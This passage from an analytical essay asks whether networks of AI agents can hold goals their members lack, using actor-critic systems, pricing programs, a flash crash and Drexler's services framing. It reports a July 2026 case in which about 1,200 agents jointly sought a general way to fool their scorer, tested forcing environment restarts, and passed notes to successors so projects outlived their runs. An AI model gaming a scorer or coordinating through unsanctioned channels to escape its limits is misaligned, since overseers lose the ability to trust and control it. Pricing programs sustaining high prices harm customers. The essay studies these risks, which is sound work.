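After 40 years, most of the surviving networks are hard to switch off, although nobody wanted that and none of them needs to resist a technician. Like a thermostat, a single network doesn't adapt, but the process that selects networks does, so a tax on entangled networks, for example, could reverse the trend. It seems a stretch to say that any particular network aims to stay on, but people trying to keep control would face much the same difficulty as if it did.

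Division of labour is the only one of these routes that could give a network a goal that it actively pursues but no member holds. An actor-critic system, a standard design for learning by trial and error, is a small example. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues show that the critic aims only for accurate predictions, not for reward, and that the actor responds to changes in the world only through the critic's ratings. Yet together they steer the world towards reward. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the world.

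This proves that a system can pursue a goal that none of its parts has. It is much weaker evidence that such a goal could arise without anyone choosing it, because the engineers who joined the actor to the critic also chose the reward.

### How the cases fare

| Case | Does a group goal help prediction? | Did the group form judgments of its own? | Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? |
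|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | No | No | Some firms would, but not the market as a whole |
| Pricing programs | Yes, for someone who sees only prices | No | Each program would while learning, but not for the pair's sake |
| July 2026 agents | Yes, to some extent | Perhaps in some teams | Yes, but so would its members |

The flash crash is the easiest case, because prices rose after the five-second halt instead of resuming their fall. The fund's selling program was much like the thermostat, since it had no price limit and would have kept selling however far the price fell.

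Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs look more purposeful, because they punished a forced price cut and then returned to high prices. But programs that each pursue their own profit would be expected to do this too. Their prices should also fall close to the competitive level when they give little weight to future profit, which would not follow from a joint aim.

The two explanations would be easier to tell apart in a case where the pair's interest conflicts with one firm's. Suppose the two firms would earn the most in total if firm B charged so much that it sold almost nothing. A pair with a joint aim would have B charge that price, but B's program would not choose it, because the program learns only from B's profit.

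The July 2026 agents come closest to having a group aim. If the group wanted a general way to fool the scorer, that would explain why it pursued several methods at once and switched between them.

The agents also ran something like the causal test on themselves. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents hoped that a restart of their environment might help them, and one volunteered to try to force it. That agent never reported back. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried, concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt. The group had learned what an action did and changed its behaviour. Later, PHASEONE[big] sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to attack. When they found none, PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest.

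Each agent would probably have reacted the same way alone, given the same information. Most of them had nearly the same goal, and in that situation Kenton and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a group of agents from a single one.

The agents' sacrifices are better evidence that the network had an aim of its own. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help them, and one called this altruistic in its reasoning. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. However, OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, so helping peers may have been a goal of each agent rather than of the network.

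The result is mixed on List and Pettit's condition. Ownership and veto rules let some teams reach decisions that bound a member who disagreed, as when one agent gave up its plan to email a researcher. But the 1,200 agents had no procedure for settling what they believed or wanted as a group. Opinions on the board changed much as they do in any crowd. For example, agents thought for a time that memory shortages caused the restarts, then dropped the idea as others reported counterexamples.

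Hugging Face activity dropped after the attack's main coordinators stopped on 12 July, partly because it had revealed little of use about the scorer. By the next day, the remaining agents had returned to OpenAI's own systems. They all had the same reason to continue as before, which could explain why the network seemed to have an aim of its own.

The group therefore probably had an aim, in the limited sense that its members shared one. OpenAI had told each agent to solve its task by the permitted method, and nobody had asked the agents to find a general way of cheating. There is no good evidence that the group had a goal that none of its members held. Riedl's measure of synergy could not provide such evidence, because even a lamp with two switches has synergy but no goals.

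### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) challenges the assumption that very capable AI has to be an agent. He objects that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a comprehensive set of services instead.

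*AI Services (CAIS)*, on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent, by contrast, pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that a technology base can supply agents but is not itself an agent. A later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, includes AI research among the possible services, so progress in AI would not depend on building one general agent.

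Human economies make it plausible that a network can be very capable without having aims of its own. The laboratories, workshops and offices of a large city can do far more than any one person, but this does not make the city a single agent with a plan.

Hammond and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this arrangement would last. A system made of narrow parts can lack the limits of each part. For example, a short-sighted actor and a passive critic can together learn to plan far ahead. They also expect AI systems that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage, which gives companies a reason to sell agents even where a set of services would do. An engineer had to connect the actor and critic, but a company that wants a complete product has good reason to have its engineers connect such parts.

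The July 2026 agents are a more awkward example. Each had one task, a fixed budget and a run that would end, so on paper it met much of the definition of a service. But PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newcomer with more budget, and others did something similar as their runs ended. This let the group's projects outlast the agents that had started them, despite the limits on each agent.

A defender of Drexler could answer that these were persistent agents with a channel that OpenAI never meant them to have. A translation service that receives a text and returns a translation cannot take over another service's unfinished project. This is a good answer, but it makes the arrangement's safety depend on what the services can send one another. Somebody would have to keep those channels narrow while customers asked for services that work together more easily.
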